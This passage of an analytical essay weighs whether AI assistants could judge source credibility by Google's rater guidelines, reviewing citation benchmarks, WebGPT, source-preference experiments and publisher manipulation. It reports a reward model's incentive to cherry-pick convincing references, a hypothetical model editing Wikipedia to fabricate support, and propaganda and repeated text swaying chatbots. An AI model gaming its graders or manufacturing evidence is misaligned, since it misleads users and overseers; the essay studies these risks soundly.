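According to the paper's abstract, up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but the introduction puts the figure at up to 90%. The results range from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, so 96% describes the worst of the ten models. The average across the models is about 88%, and the paper doesn't explain where the 90% comes from. All these figures are percentages of answers, not users, and they exclude answers without any citation the researchers could evaluate.

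An answer counts as flawed if one citation fails any of the three tests, so answers with more citations are more likely to count as flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer. Only 13.1% of its citations failed on fidelity, but 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such failure. An answer with twelve good citations and a bad one about a minor detail counts the same as an answer with no good citations. A developer would learn more by checking the citation for the sentence the user is most likely to act on.

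### SourceBench and the quality of cited pages

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assesses page quality more directly. It uses 100 questions, divided equally among shopping, multi-step research, fact-checking, debates and questions from Quora. The 3,996 sources it collected came from 12 systems: eight language models with web search, three AI search tools and Google Search.

A language model scored each source from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, author accountability, owner accountability, website authority and clear layout. In the overall score, each content criterion has one and a half times the weight of each of the other five.

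Much of this resembles Google's manual, which the paper cites. The relevance levels use the names of the Needs Met scale. But the scoring breaks two of Google's rules. Any website with a .gov or .edu address automatically gets full marks for authority, an exemption that Google doesn't allow. SourceBench also lets other strengths make up for a lack of trust. A page with dangerous false claims gets a 1 for accuracy, but if it gets a 5 on everything else, its overall score is 87 out of 100, which only one of the 12 systems exceeded on average.

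The accuracy criterion also partly tests whether a page has references. Claims that cite primary sources earn a 5, while plausible claims without evidence or links earn a 3. The 2008 study of breast cancer pages is a reason to be cautious about such visible signs.

GPT-5's sources scored highest at 89.1, followed by those of Grok 4.1 Fast at 83.4. The remaining ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8, including Google Search in seventh place at 79.9. The differences among these ten are so small that a different set of questions could easily change their order.

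The evidence that the automatic judge agrees with people is thin. Two graduate students graded 45 pages, and the examples in the judge's instructions came from these pages. Jin and colleagues measured the judge's error on the same 45 pages, so it may well make larger errors on new ones. They report that its scores stay within 0.5 points of the human graders' on every criterion, but their table shows average errors of 0.56 for relevance, 0.54 for the owner's accountability and 0.91 for freshness.

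Yiying Zhang, the corresponding author, is also affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. This doesn't show that the ranking is biased, but someone without a stake in the result should repeat it with new human labels. In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues gave two DeepSeek models either Gensee or Tavily, the lowest-ranked system, as a search tool. The standard model found better sources with Gensee (76.0 against 70.1), but the reasoning model did slightly better with Tavily (75.8 against 74.1).

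SourceBench and CiteTrace both find that GPT-5 favours authoritative sources. But SourceBench never checks whether a page supports the sentence that cites it, and GPT-5 came eighth out of ten on fidelity in CiteTrace. Even if the extraction method exaggerates that result, a developer who relied only on a page standard would miss the problem. Page scores are useful for comparing the average quality of the sources that different systems choose, but they need a separate fidelity check, and premise 4 is false without one.

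### Whether better sources make answers more accurate

CiteTrace doesn't grade answers for accuracy, which a developer might care about more than citations. One of its examples suggests that a good answer can have bad citations. When asked how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models concluded that standard supplements contain very little. Yet none of the citations from the two Claude models failed on fidelity, while the failure rates for the Google and Perplexity models were between 80% and 100%.

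Jin and colleagues compared source scores with the accuracy of answers on a set of difficult research questions. GPT-5 had the best sources and the most correct answers, at 18.3%. The published figures for nine systems give a correlation of about 0.77, but this falls to about 0.30 without GPT-5. The comparison also uses each system's source score for all types of question, not just the research questions. GPT-5 may be better both at finding sources and at working out answers, so the correlation doesn't show that better sources caused better answers.

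Better sources didn't guarantee that an answer acknowledged disagreement. On debate questions, GPT-5's sources were rated much higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, but GPT-5 scored 0.38 for recognising that an issue is disputed, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.72.

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had people judge both the answers given and the sources used by a University of Iceland service for questions about the European Union. The test took place before Iceland's referendum on resuming membership talks. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five experts reviewed 449 of the answers.

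The experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), usually as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles much less often, and only for being out of date. But web search answered more of the questions, because the archive's articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often didn't cover recent events. Most of the difference in answer quality disappeared when the researchers set aside whether an answer addressed the question. Fluency and relevance did not indicate that a web-search answer's sources were sound.

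Vetted sources therefore didn't make the answers clearly better in other respects. But the study can't isolate the effect of trustworthiness, because the trusted articles were also much older. It also shows another limit on premise 4, since an article that experts approved in 2013 may still be excellent on the history of the European Union but useless for a question about 2026.

*MedFact* (2025) also found that authority is a poor substitute for relevance. It tested how well two language models found errors in Chinese medical texts when given either closely relevant references or references from authoritative medical sources. With the authoritative references, both models had a lower combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms (0.62 instead of 0.68 for one, and 0.68 instead of 0.71 for the other). The researchers think loosely related references misled the models. An assistant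 that prefers famous medical websites could make the same mistake if it accepts a general page on insomnia when the question is about pregnancy.

Other medical studies compare answers with and without retrieved documents. In *Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries*, retrieval raised the median accuracy score from 3 to 4. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, an older experiment with 100 questions about eye health, gave models access to about 70,000 specialist documents. Their score for supporting statements with evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48, but their accuracy score fell from 3.52 to 3.23. Good documents can therefore improve an answer's citations while making the answer less accurate. Neither study compares good sources with poor ones.

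To measure the effect of source quality, researchers would have to give the same model the same question with two sets of pages that are equally relevant but have very different quality scores. For the sleep-medicine question, one set could contain the health agency's current advice and the other the manufacturer's page and the abandoned guidance. Specialists who don't know which set the model received would then count the errors in its answers. If the answers were equally accurate, the model would presumably be using what it learned in training to correct for bad sources, and page quality would matter mainly to readers who follow the links.

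## Training or instructing a model to choose credible sources

Even if better sources make answers more accurate, a developer still has to get the assistant to use them. Premise 5 of the case for borrowing the manual is that training or instruction can do this. An assistant that describes credible sources correctly but still cites the herbal company's blog would not meet the standard.

### How OpenAI trained WebGPT

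In 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model that couldn't look anything up, to use a simple text browser. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes the resulting research system, also called WebGPT. It typed commands to search Bing, follow links and copy passages, which became the references for its answers. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

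The model first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 examples recorded by people. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, using this procedure:

1. Read the question, the first answer and its references.
2. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
3. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer is.
4. Do the same for the other answer.
5. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
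6. Decide which answer is better overall.

The contractors counted a claim as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it up, and they did not have to research the facts themselves. Unsupported information mattered most in the overall decision, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question. An answer could therefore lose the comparison because of an untrustworthy reference.

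About 16,000 of these comparisons went into training a reward model, which scored each answer together with its references. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted probability that a contractor will prefer it is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it estimates a 73% chance that people will prefer that answer, and a two-point lead raises the estimate to 88%. For each question, the best version of WebGPT browsed and answered 64 times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score. People preferred these selected answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, and to answers by the people who had demonstrated how to use the browser 56% of the time.

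### What the comparisons left out

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the contractors' overall decisions, not on their trustworthiness ratings, and treated "much better" and "better" as the same answer. They also tried training it to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, contractors could skip everything except the overall decision in 90% of their tasks.

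It is hard for a reward model to learn a standard for sources from training data that don't record why contractors preferred an answer. One contractor may prefer an answer because it is clearer, while another may prefer it because the alternative cites a blog. A developer who wanted the model to learn Google's standard could collect pairs of answers with the same text but different references, so that contractors would have only the sources to judge.

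Nakano and colleagues write that they made difficult decisions about how to rate the trustworthiness of sources, and that WebGPT seemed to learn little of this nuance. On a test of popular misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and it did better than GPT-3, which had no browser. The researchers believe this is partly because Bing's filtering and their own instructions favoured reliable sources. But WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. For example, when asked whether making a wish after a dream brings success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

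The WebGPT paper suggests that the model had probably seen too few questions of this kind in training. That is plausible, since requests for a simple explanation of magnets, for example, would seldom lead the model to pages about wishes. The result is encouraging but weak evidence for premise 5. WebGPT differed from GPT-3 in its search engine, its training and its instructions, so the comparison can't show how much the instructions about trustworthy sources contributed.

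### Credible and convincing evidence

Evidence for a claim is *credible* to the extent that it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. It is *convincing* to the extent that it leads people or models to accept the claim. A supplement company would praise its capsule whether or not the capsule was safe, so its praise has almost no credibility. But a long list of references and a photograph of someone in a white coat could still make the praise convincing.

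A reward model learns what convinces the people who label its training data. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing, even if the references don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

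Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can also amplify a reward model's errors. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of relying on a polished sales page that the reward model rates too highly. Among 64 independent answers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If the reward model overrates the page enough, it will usually rank that answer first. Selection then improves most answers while also favouring the mistakes that labellers are worst at noticing.

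A model with more freedom could create its own convincing evidence. Nakano and colleagues give the example of editing Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because its browser could only search and follow links.

One proposed remedy is debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the sleep-medicine example, one model might cite the seller's article and another might point out who wrote it. A developer could also give labellers the results of reputation research on each publisher. Labellers would then be harder to fool, so the evidence that convinces them would more often be credible.

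### Which sources models favour without special training

A developer doesn't start with a neutral model. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models that anyone can download, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The study gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

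The researchers first measured how likely each model was to choose each version when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry and a social media user, and measured how much the probability changed. Because everything was fictional, the models couldn't recall the right answer or a real newspaper's track record. The researchers presented each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second table.

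All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked governments first, newspapers next, and individual people and social media users last. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

A developer who wants to use Google's manual can build partly on this ranking. Preferring institutions is a reasonable default when a model has no other information about a source. But this default judges a source by its type, and the manual's checks apply to governments too. The preference for popularity conflicts with the manual more directly, because Google tells raters to ignore statistics such as a website's traffic.

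Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's choices and was significantly stronger. In 38, it significantly favoured the opposite source. A developer who tests a model by asking it to rate publishers could therefore be misled about which ones it will favour in practice.

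Most of the models also chose a side when they had no good reason to. The researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". When the tables had sources, nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 13%. An assistant that finds two agencies with different advice should usually report the disagreement, so its developer may have to train it to do that.

### What repetition does

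The preference for institutions turned out to be fragile. The researchers had a government source contradict social media users, then gave the users' version extra support in three ways. The last column shows how far the average preference moved:

| Support for the social media version | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |
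| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 |

Printing one user's table twice made all the models prefer it to the government's table. Naming a second user above a single table had far less effect, even though only this change added a source. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. An assistant that retrieves three rewrites of one press release could make the same mistake.

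Schuster and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the models to identify the sources for each option, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition. The instruction helped, but in most cases the models still didn't return to their original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to give the same answers when tables were repeated as the original gave when they weren't. They also told it to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training examples had contained only newspapers and individual people, so the improvement carried over to new types of source.

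This is good evidence for part of premise 5, since it shows that training can make a model stick to a ranking of sources under pressure, while an instruction alone may not be enough. GPT-5's suitable sources in CiteTrace also support this, though its search tool may be partly responsible for them. But Gemma learned to apply its existing ranking more consistently, whereas following Google's manual would require learning new distinctions, such as the one between a professional society and a splinter group with a similar name.

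The experiment also used tidy tables and made the models answer without reasoning step by step. A current assistant that reasons before it answers may detect that two passages are identical. Its developer can test this by adding copies of a weak page to the search results and checking whether the answer changes.

### Other things that persuade models

Schuster and colleagues review earlier experiments in which models were influenced by other features of a passage, as well as repetition and official names. The models favoured passages that were more relevant to the question, agreed with what the model had learned in training, or came from another language model. It is sensible to reward relevance, but a preference for familiar claims is more dangerous, because an assistant searches the web partly to correct what it learned in training, and this preference makes it less likely to favour passages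 that do so.

More recent work has looked at preferences among sources of the same type. According to the same review, Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that political bias strongly influences which news outlets models cite. In 2026 Khan and colleagues found that AI agents have consistent hidden preferences among news, academic and shopping sources. These preferences may be justified, since some newspapers are more accurate than others. But a developer who hasn't measured them can't tell whether a written standard has replaced them or whether they still affect which sources the model chooses.

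### Weighting sources by reliability

If a developer knew how often each source was right, the assistant could calculate how much weight to give each one when they conflict. The simplest case is a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand, the sources make mistakes independently, and each source is right with a known probability *p*.

If a source says "yes", the odds of "yes" become *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Each further source that says "yes" multiplies the odds by its own ratio, and each one that says "no" divides them. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so every source gets a vote with the weight

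weight = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, as it should, because its answer is no better than a coin toss.

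| Sources that agree | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One that is right 90% of the time | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Three that are right 60% of the time | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Three that are right 70% of the time | 0.85 | 2.54 |

If a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts three that are each right 60% of the time, the single source has a 73% chance of being correct. But if the three are each right 70% of the time, they have a 59% chance of being correct.

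But if the three sources copied one another, they count as one source with a weight of 0.85, and the chance that the single source disagreeing with them is correct rises to 79%. The models in the repetition experiment instead gave one user's claim far more weight because it appeared twice. An assistant should therefore group pages that share an origin before it adds up votes.

The condition that both answers are equally likely also matters. If a claim has a 1% chance of being true before anyone looks it up, the starting total is ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99), or −4.60. Two independent sources, each 90% reliable, add 4.39, which leaves the total slightly negative and the claim with a 45% chance of being true. So an assistant that finds two good news sites reporting a miracle cure has a reason to keep looking.

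Agreement among weaker sources counts for more on open questions, because independent sources are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. If a question has ten possible answers and mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a source's weight becomes ln(9*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The source at 90% then has a weight of 4.39, while three agreeing sources at 60% have a combined weight of 7.81. Agreement doesn't help much with popular myths, where most of the mistakes fall on one answer.

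### Estimating reliability from agreement

In practice nobody hands the developer a value of *p*. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate it by checking sources against each other, much as Dong and colleagues did for websites. The newer method has these steps:

1. Write a few hundred factual questions and have a language model answer each one from each source separately.
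2. Discard answers that the source's documents don't support, and group answers that mean the same thing.
3. Let the sources vote, with equal weights at first.
4. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the winners.
5. Repeat the vote with the new weights until they settle.

To answer a new question, the system goes down its list of sources from the most reliable, stops when it has found four with relevant information, and takes a vote weighted by reliability. In one example, the question is when the television series *Shameless* returns for its eighth season. Two sources give November 2018 and one gives November 2017. An equal vote would wrongly choose 2018, but the weighted vote chooses 2017 because the system estimated the reliability of that source at 0.89 and of the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

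Hwang and colleagues mostly tested the method on simulated sources whose reliability they had set. With 1,000 sources, the system was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% when it used every source, and it processed 99% less text. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking for relevance lowered accuracy to 68.9%, because the sources that are most reliable on average are often not the ones best suited to a particular question.

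They also estimated the reliability of two unnamed politicians and a social media account that posts breaking news. They compared the politicians' claims with verdicts by the fact-checking website PolitiFact and checked the account's posts by hand:

| Source | Estimated share of true claims | Share according to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
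| Social media account | 66.0% | 73.8% |

These estimates are fairly close, but the system used Google News to check the claims and may have found articles that reported the fact-checkers' verdicts. It would find less evidence about a claim that nobody has investigated, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult for this reason. The figures also describe an unusual selection of claims. PolitiFact doesn't check statements that are obviously true, so 16.5% is not the share of all Politician A's statements that are true.

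Hwang and colleagues use a simpler weight than the logarithm, *N* × *w* − 1, where *w* is the source's estimated reliability and *N* is normally the number of sources. With nine sources, three rated 60% reliable would outvote one rated 90% on a yes-or-no question, by 13.2 to 7.1. They explain that *N* stands for the largest possible number of different answers, so a developer could set it to 2 for such questions. The 90% source would then win by 0.8 to 0.6. It also wins with the logarithm.

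### A rating of High is not a probability

Google's manual doesn't give *p*, the probability that a statement from a given source is true. A High rating means that a page achieves its purpose well, and it doesn't correspond to 90% or any other share of true statements. To turn ratings into weights, a developer would need specialists to check a sample of claims from pages at each rating level, separately for each topic.

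The results might show that the levels differ less in accuracy than one would expect from their names. Suppose claims on High medical pages are right 92% of the time and claims on Medium pages 88%. The weights are then 2.44 and 1.99, so two independent Medium pages that agree outweigh a High page that contradicts them. A model that always sided with the higher rating would make more mistakes than one that added up the weights.

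Small samples also make the weights unreliable. If a website was right in nine of ten checks, its true rate could plausibly be between 60% and 98%, which means a weight between about 0.4 and 4.0. A website that was right in all of three checks would get an infinite weight, and no amount of contrary evidence could outweigh it. Berend and Kontorovich show that a Bayesian rule, which starts with an assumption about how reliable sources tend to be, solves this problem. If every value of *p* is equally likely at the start, the rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. Three out of three then becomes four out of five, which gives a weight of 1.39.

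Most publishers will have no record of checked claims. For these, a developer could start with the manual's ratings, giving more trust to publishers that experts recommend, and gradually replace those ratings with results from checking each publisher's claims.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the edition of 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and transparency require a model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes following professional norms and doing reliable work.

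An honest assistant that has found only the herbal company's blog should tell the user so, and a careful one should look for a better source. But an assistant can have these values and still not know how to recognise that the blog belongs to a herbal company, or how much that matters.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec's chain of command as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. A user may tell the assistant to search only one newspaper, and the assistant can comply, but that doesn't make the newspaper accurate. The assistant therefore needs separate rules for deciding whose instructions to follow and for judging which sources are credible.

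In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favour good judgement over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. They accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. In their view, rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

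All three reasons for using rules seem to apply to choosing sources for medical questions: a wrong dose can kill someone, repeating a table was enough to change 13 models' choices, and publishers profit when an assistant trusts their pages. The case for rules is much weaker for a question about which running shoes suit wide feet.

Askell and colleagues also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If it must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, it might learn to put protecting itself above helping people. A rule to cite only official websites could similarly teach a model to protect itself by citing an institution instead of evaluating the evidence. The manual's own rules are less likely to do this if the developer includes the reasons for them. A model given the reason that the owner of a medical page matters can also infer why the owner of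 a page about baroque pearls usually doesn't.

Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* mentions supplementary guidelines on specific issues, including medical advice and the use of tools. A standard for choosing sources could be one of these guidelines, and the constitution would take precedence if the two conflicted.

### What the manual would add

The manual's main contribution would be definitions and worked examples for cases where a general principle leaves the choice open:

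| What the assistant finds | What honesty and good judgement suggest | What the manual adds |
|---|---|---|
| A product review by the seller | Be wary of it | Work out the page's true purpose first; a disguised sales page is Lowest |
| Patients' accounts of a treatment | Say that they are personal accounts | Use them for what the treatment was like, not for whether it works |
| An unfamiliar medical association | Look into it | Search outside its website and give most weight to what experts in the field say |
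| A tidy medical page with no named owner | Express uncertainty | Treat the missing owner as a serious fault, even if the text looks accurate |

The examples may be more useful than the definitions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples in OpenAI's document, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Google's manual has many easy examples too, but it also has harder ones, such as the ballet shoe forum, the cancer patients' page and the hacked page on a respectable website. A developer could use pages like these to write pairs of answers for training, and reserve some pages to test whether the model has learned the distinction or only memorised the verdicts.

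The developer would still need a rule for questions where every available page is poor. If the assistant could find only an unsigned summary about sleep medicines in pregnancy, it could report what the page recommends, explain that nobody takes responsibility for it, and tell the user to ask a pharmacist before taking anything.

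## What happens when publishers write for the standard

If an assistant distrusts unsigned medical pages, the owner of the unsigned summary about sleep medicines has a reason to add a name. If the owner is a pharmacist, the name is useful to readers. But a company that sells capsules can also add a name, even an invented one. Premise 6 of the case for borrowing the manual is that scores stay informative once publishers try to raise them.

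### Goodhart's law

A measure becomes a target when people reward others for scoring well on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but "Goodhart's law" now refers to the general tendency of measures to become less informative when they become targets.

Suppose half the web pages about a medicine are accurate. A medical reviewer's name appears on 80% of the accurate pages and 20% of the inaccurate ones, so a page with a named reviewer has an 80% chance of being accurate. Assistants then start to prefer such pages, and the publishers of inaccurate pages respond by adding names until 70% of their pages have one. The chance that a page with a named reviewer is accurate falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance for any page.

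If publishers could list a reviewer's name only by hiring a real reviewer who corrected their mistakes, more pages would be accurate and the name would still be evidence of accuracy. Rewarding a sign of credibility therefore weakens it as evidence most when it is easier to fake than to earn.

### How Google uses the ratings

Google says ratings "don't directly impact" how a page appears in its results. In May 2026 John Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, wrote that the manual is insightful but "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), which reported his remark, adds that the manual is still a guide to the kind of page Google wants to rank.

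The court record in United States v. Google, an antitrust case about the company's search monopoly, shows a closer connection between ratings and rankings. The September 2025 opinion on remedies (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes two ranking models, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, that rely mainly on search logs and scores from human raters. The court cites testimony by Pandu Nayak, who also explained the information satisfaction score.

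Other documents suggest that this is common. Trial slides published by the US Department of Justice (2023) list several more ranking components that Google trains or fine-tunes on rating data, including RankBrain and DeepRank. According to notes on a Google engineer's account, which the department also published, Google fits most of its ranking signals by regression, meaning it looks for the formula that best matches data such as page content, users' clicks and raters' labels.

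The two accounts are compatible. A Lowest rating for the herbal company's blog doesn't itself lower the blog's ranking, but a model may learn from it and many other ratings what low-scoring pages have in common. The model then applies those patterns to every page, including those no rater has seen. Publishers therefore have a reason to imitate what raters like.

These documents don't show how much the models learn about credibility. They mostly refer to rating data in general or to information satisfaction scores, so the models may have learned more from judgments of relevance than from Page Quality ratings.

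Google also uses the scores as an internal target. The company told the court that it sets yearly goals for search quality, measured by the information satisfaction score, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*. If raters tend to overrate polished pages, a team could meet its goal by ranking those pages higher. Google's experiments with real users are a partial safeguard because they don't depend on raters, but users may like the same polished pages.

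Using ratings for both training and testing makes this worse, because a model trained to please raters will look good when raters test it. Clarke and Dietz saw an extreme version of this problem when they let an automatic judge reorder search results and then grade them. Google can use separate ratings for each, but this won't reveal mistakes that all raters make.

Raters' scores probably already affect some AI answers. Another trial exhibit from the US Department of Justice cites FastSearch as evidence of RankEmbed's quality. Google uses FastSearch to find documents on which the Gemini app and Google's cloud customers' systems can base their answers. The court ordered Google to share some of the click and query data behind RankEmbed with competitors, but the plaintiffs accepted that it could keep the raters' scores, so developers outside Google who adopt the manual won't get them.

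### Credibility that publishers can buy or invent

Google (2025) tells raters to treat a website's description of itself as only a starting point and to look for independent evidence. This is a good defence against the simplest imitations, but publishers can also acquire a reputation that someone else earned. The manual's rules for Lowest pages cover four common tactics:

| Tactic | Why the manual rates it Lowest | What makes it hard to detect |
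|---|---|---|
| Inventing an author, with a photograph and qualifications | It deceives people about who is responsible | A real but little-known author may leave no trace either |
| Buying a trusted website's expired address for unrelated, worthless pages | It is spam that exploits the old website's standing | The old links and praise are genuine |
| Placing outside content on a reputable website to exploit its ranking | It is spam that exploits the host's standing | Legitimate guest articles can look similar |
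| Mass-producing pages that add nothing | They involve little effort and have no value of their own | A single page may look acceptable |

Suppose the Hungarian mushroom society disbands and a supplement company buys its web address. The university that used to send students to the society may still link to that address, so a search for independent evidence would find a sincere recommendation that was meant for the society's old website. An assistant could catch this by checking whether the recommendation predates the site's change of owner or subject.

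An assistant can detect mass-produced pages more easily than a rater can. A rater who gets one page about one medicine may see nothing wrong with it, while software can compare thousands of pages from the same publisher and find that they differ only in the medicine's name. Invented authors are harder to detect, because generative AI can easily produce a face, a biography and a list of articles. An assistant should verify the author with an outside body, such as a medical register, before counting their qualifications in the page's favor.

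### The European dispute over borrowed reputation

Google's treatment of outside content on reputable websites led to a dispute with the European Commission. Google introduced its policy against "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and widened it that November, according to Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026). The policy targets content such as a casino page on a respected medical website. Google's reviewers could apply a manual action, a penalty that lowered the offending section in search results.

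News publishers complained that the policy also affected sponsored sections and product reviews that earn them a fee on sales. In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to deal fairly with businesses that depend on them. Its monitoring had suggested that Google was demoting publishers' pages when their websites included content from commercial partners, as EUbusiness reported. The Commission stressed that opening a case was not a finding of wrongdoing, according to SBC News (2025). A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

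Google and the publishers both have a financial interest in the answer. Google sells advertising, so a publisher that sells sponsored articles competes with it for the same advertisers. Publishers earn money from those articles and benefit from calling them legitimate. To find out who is right, researchers could have raters score the penalised pages without seeing which website they came from, and compare the scores with those of similar pages elsewhere.

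Google offered changes in May 2026 and announced new rules on 28 August. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under this policy no longer affect results for searches from the European Economic Area. Instead, Google may separate the section from the rest of the website so that, over time, it ranks independently. Manual actions still affect results for searches from everywhere else.

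Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, explains that a demotion ranks a page lower than it would otherwise be, while separation removes the reputation it gets from the rest of the site. In the retriever's formula, a casino section might score 0.9 for quality because it is on a medical website. Separation would lower this to, say, 0.3, the score it would get by itself. A demotion could lower it to zero, however good the section was.

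Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that he said had unfairly penalised publishers, and said the Commission would monitor the new one. Google denies giving up the policy. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a formal end to the case.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that opposes the Digital Markets Act, argues that the change will let more low-quality content benefit from the rankings of reputable websites. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) notes that the old policy generally spared sponsored content that publishers clearly distinguished from their own, but it gives no measurements of search results after the change. ITIF's concern is still plausible. According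 to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026), separation isn't automatic, and a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main website's ranking signals.

Separation is still the better model for an assistant, if it happens quickly. It follows the manual's advice to research the content's creator as well as the website, and it doesn't require proof of a publisher's motive. The assistant would judge a supplement company's article by that company's reputation, wherever the article appeared.

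The new European procedure also gives publishers two of the things they lacked after the 2018 health update. Google has promised European websites quick replies with more detailed reasons, and eligible websites can take a dispute to mediation. Google made these changes only after a regulator threatened it with a fine. An AI company that sells advertising, or pays some publishers for their content, would have a similar conflict of interest when it decides which sources its assistant relies on. Such a company would be wise to offer publishers reasons and an outside appeal from the start.

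### Writing for assistants

Publishers have also begun to write for AI assistants, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Aggarwal and colleagues gave the first systematic account of it in 2024, testing several ways of rewriting pages on 10,000 queries. They measured a page's visibility by how much of the AI answer drew on it and how prominently, and the best methods increased visibility by up to 40%. Some of the most effective changes made the page look better supported, but a page could gain influence without becoming more accurate.

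In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what assistants cite in ordinary use. They put each of 614 queries three times to the web and app versions of four Chinese assistants, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and analysed 160,860 citations. A score that combined two conventional ratings of a website's search performance was not the best predictor of any outcome they examined. Defences built into conventional search rankings may therefore protect AI answers less than one would hope.

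Only 8.3% of the brands mentioned in the cited sources appeared in the answers, and the number of sources mentioning a brand was the best predictor of whether it appeared. This could be harmless, because good products get more reviews. But it also fits the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, in which printing one person's claim twice was enough to sway all 13 models. A company that can place its name on many pages may be able to create the appearance of agreement. Zhen and colleagues, who work for companies in China, report correlations, so their results don't show that planting mentions works.

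Google evidently considers the manipulation of mentions for AI a real threat. In May 2026 it warned publishers against the practice and said its spam policies also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to headlines collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

### Propaganda and missing sources

Governments can use the same methods. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, republishes Russian propaganda in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their 450 answers, and 56 of the answers linked to the network's articles.

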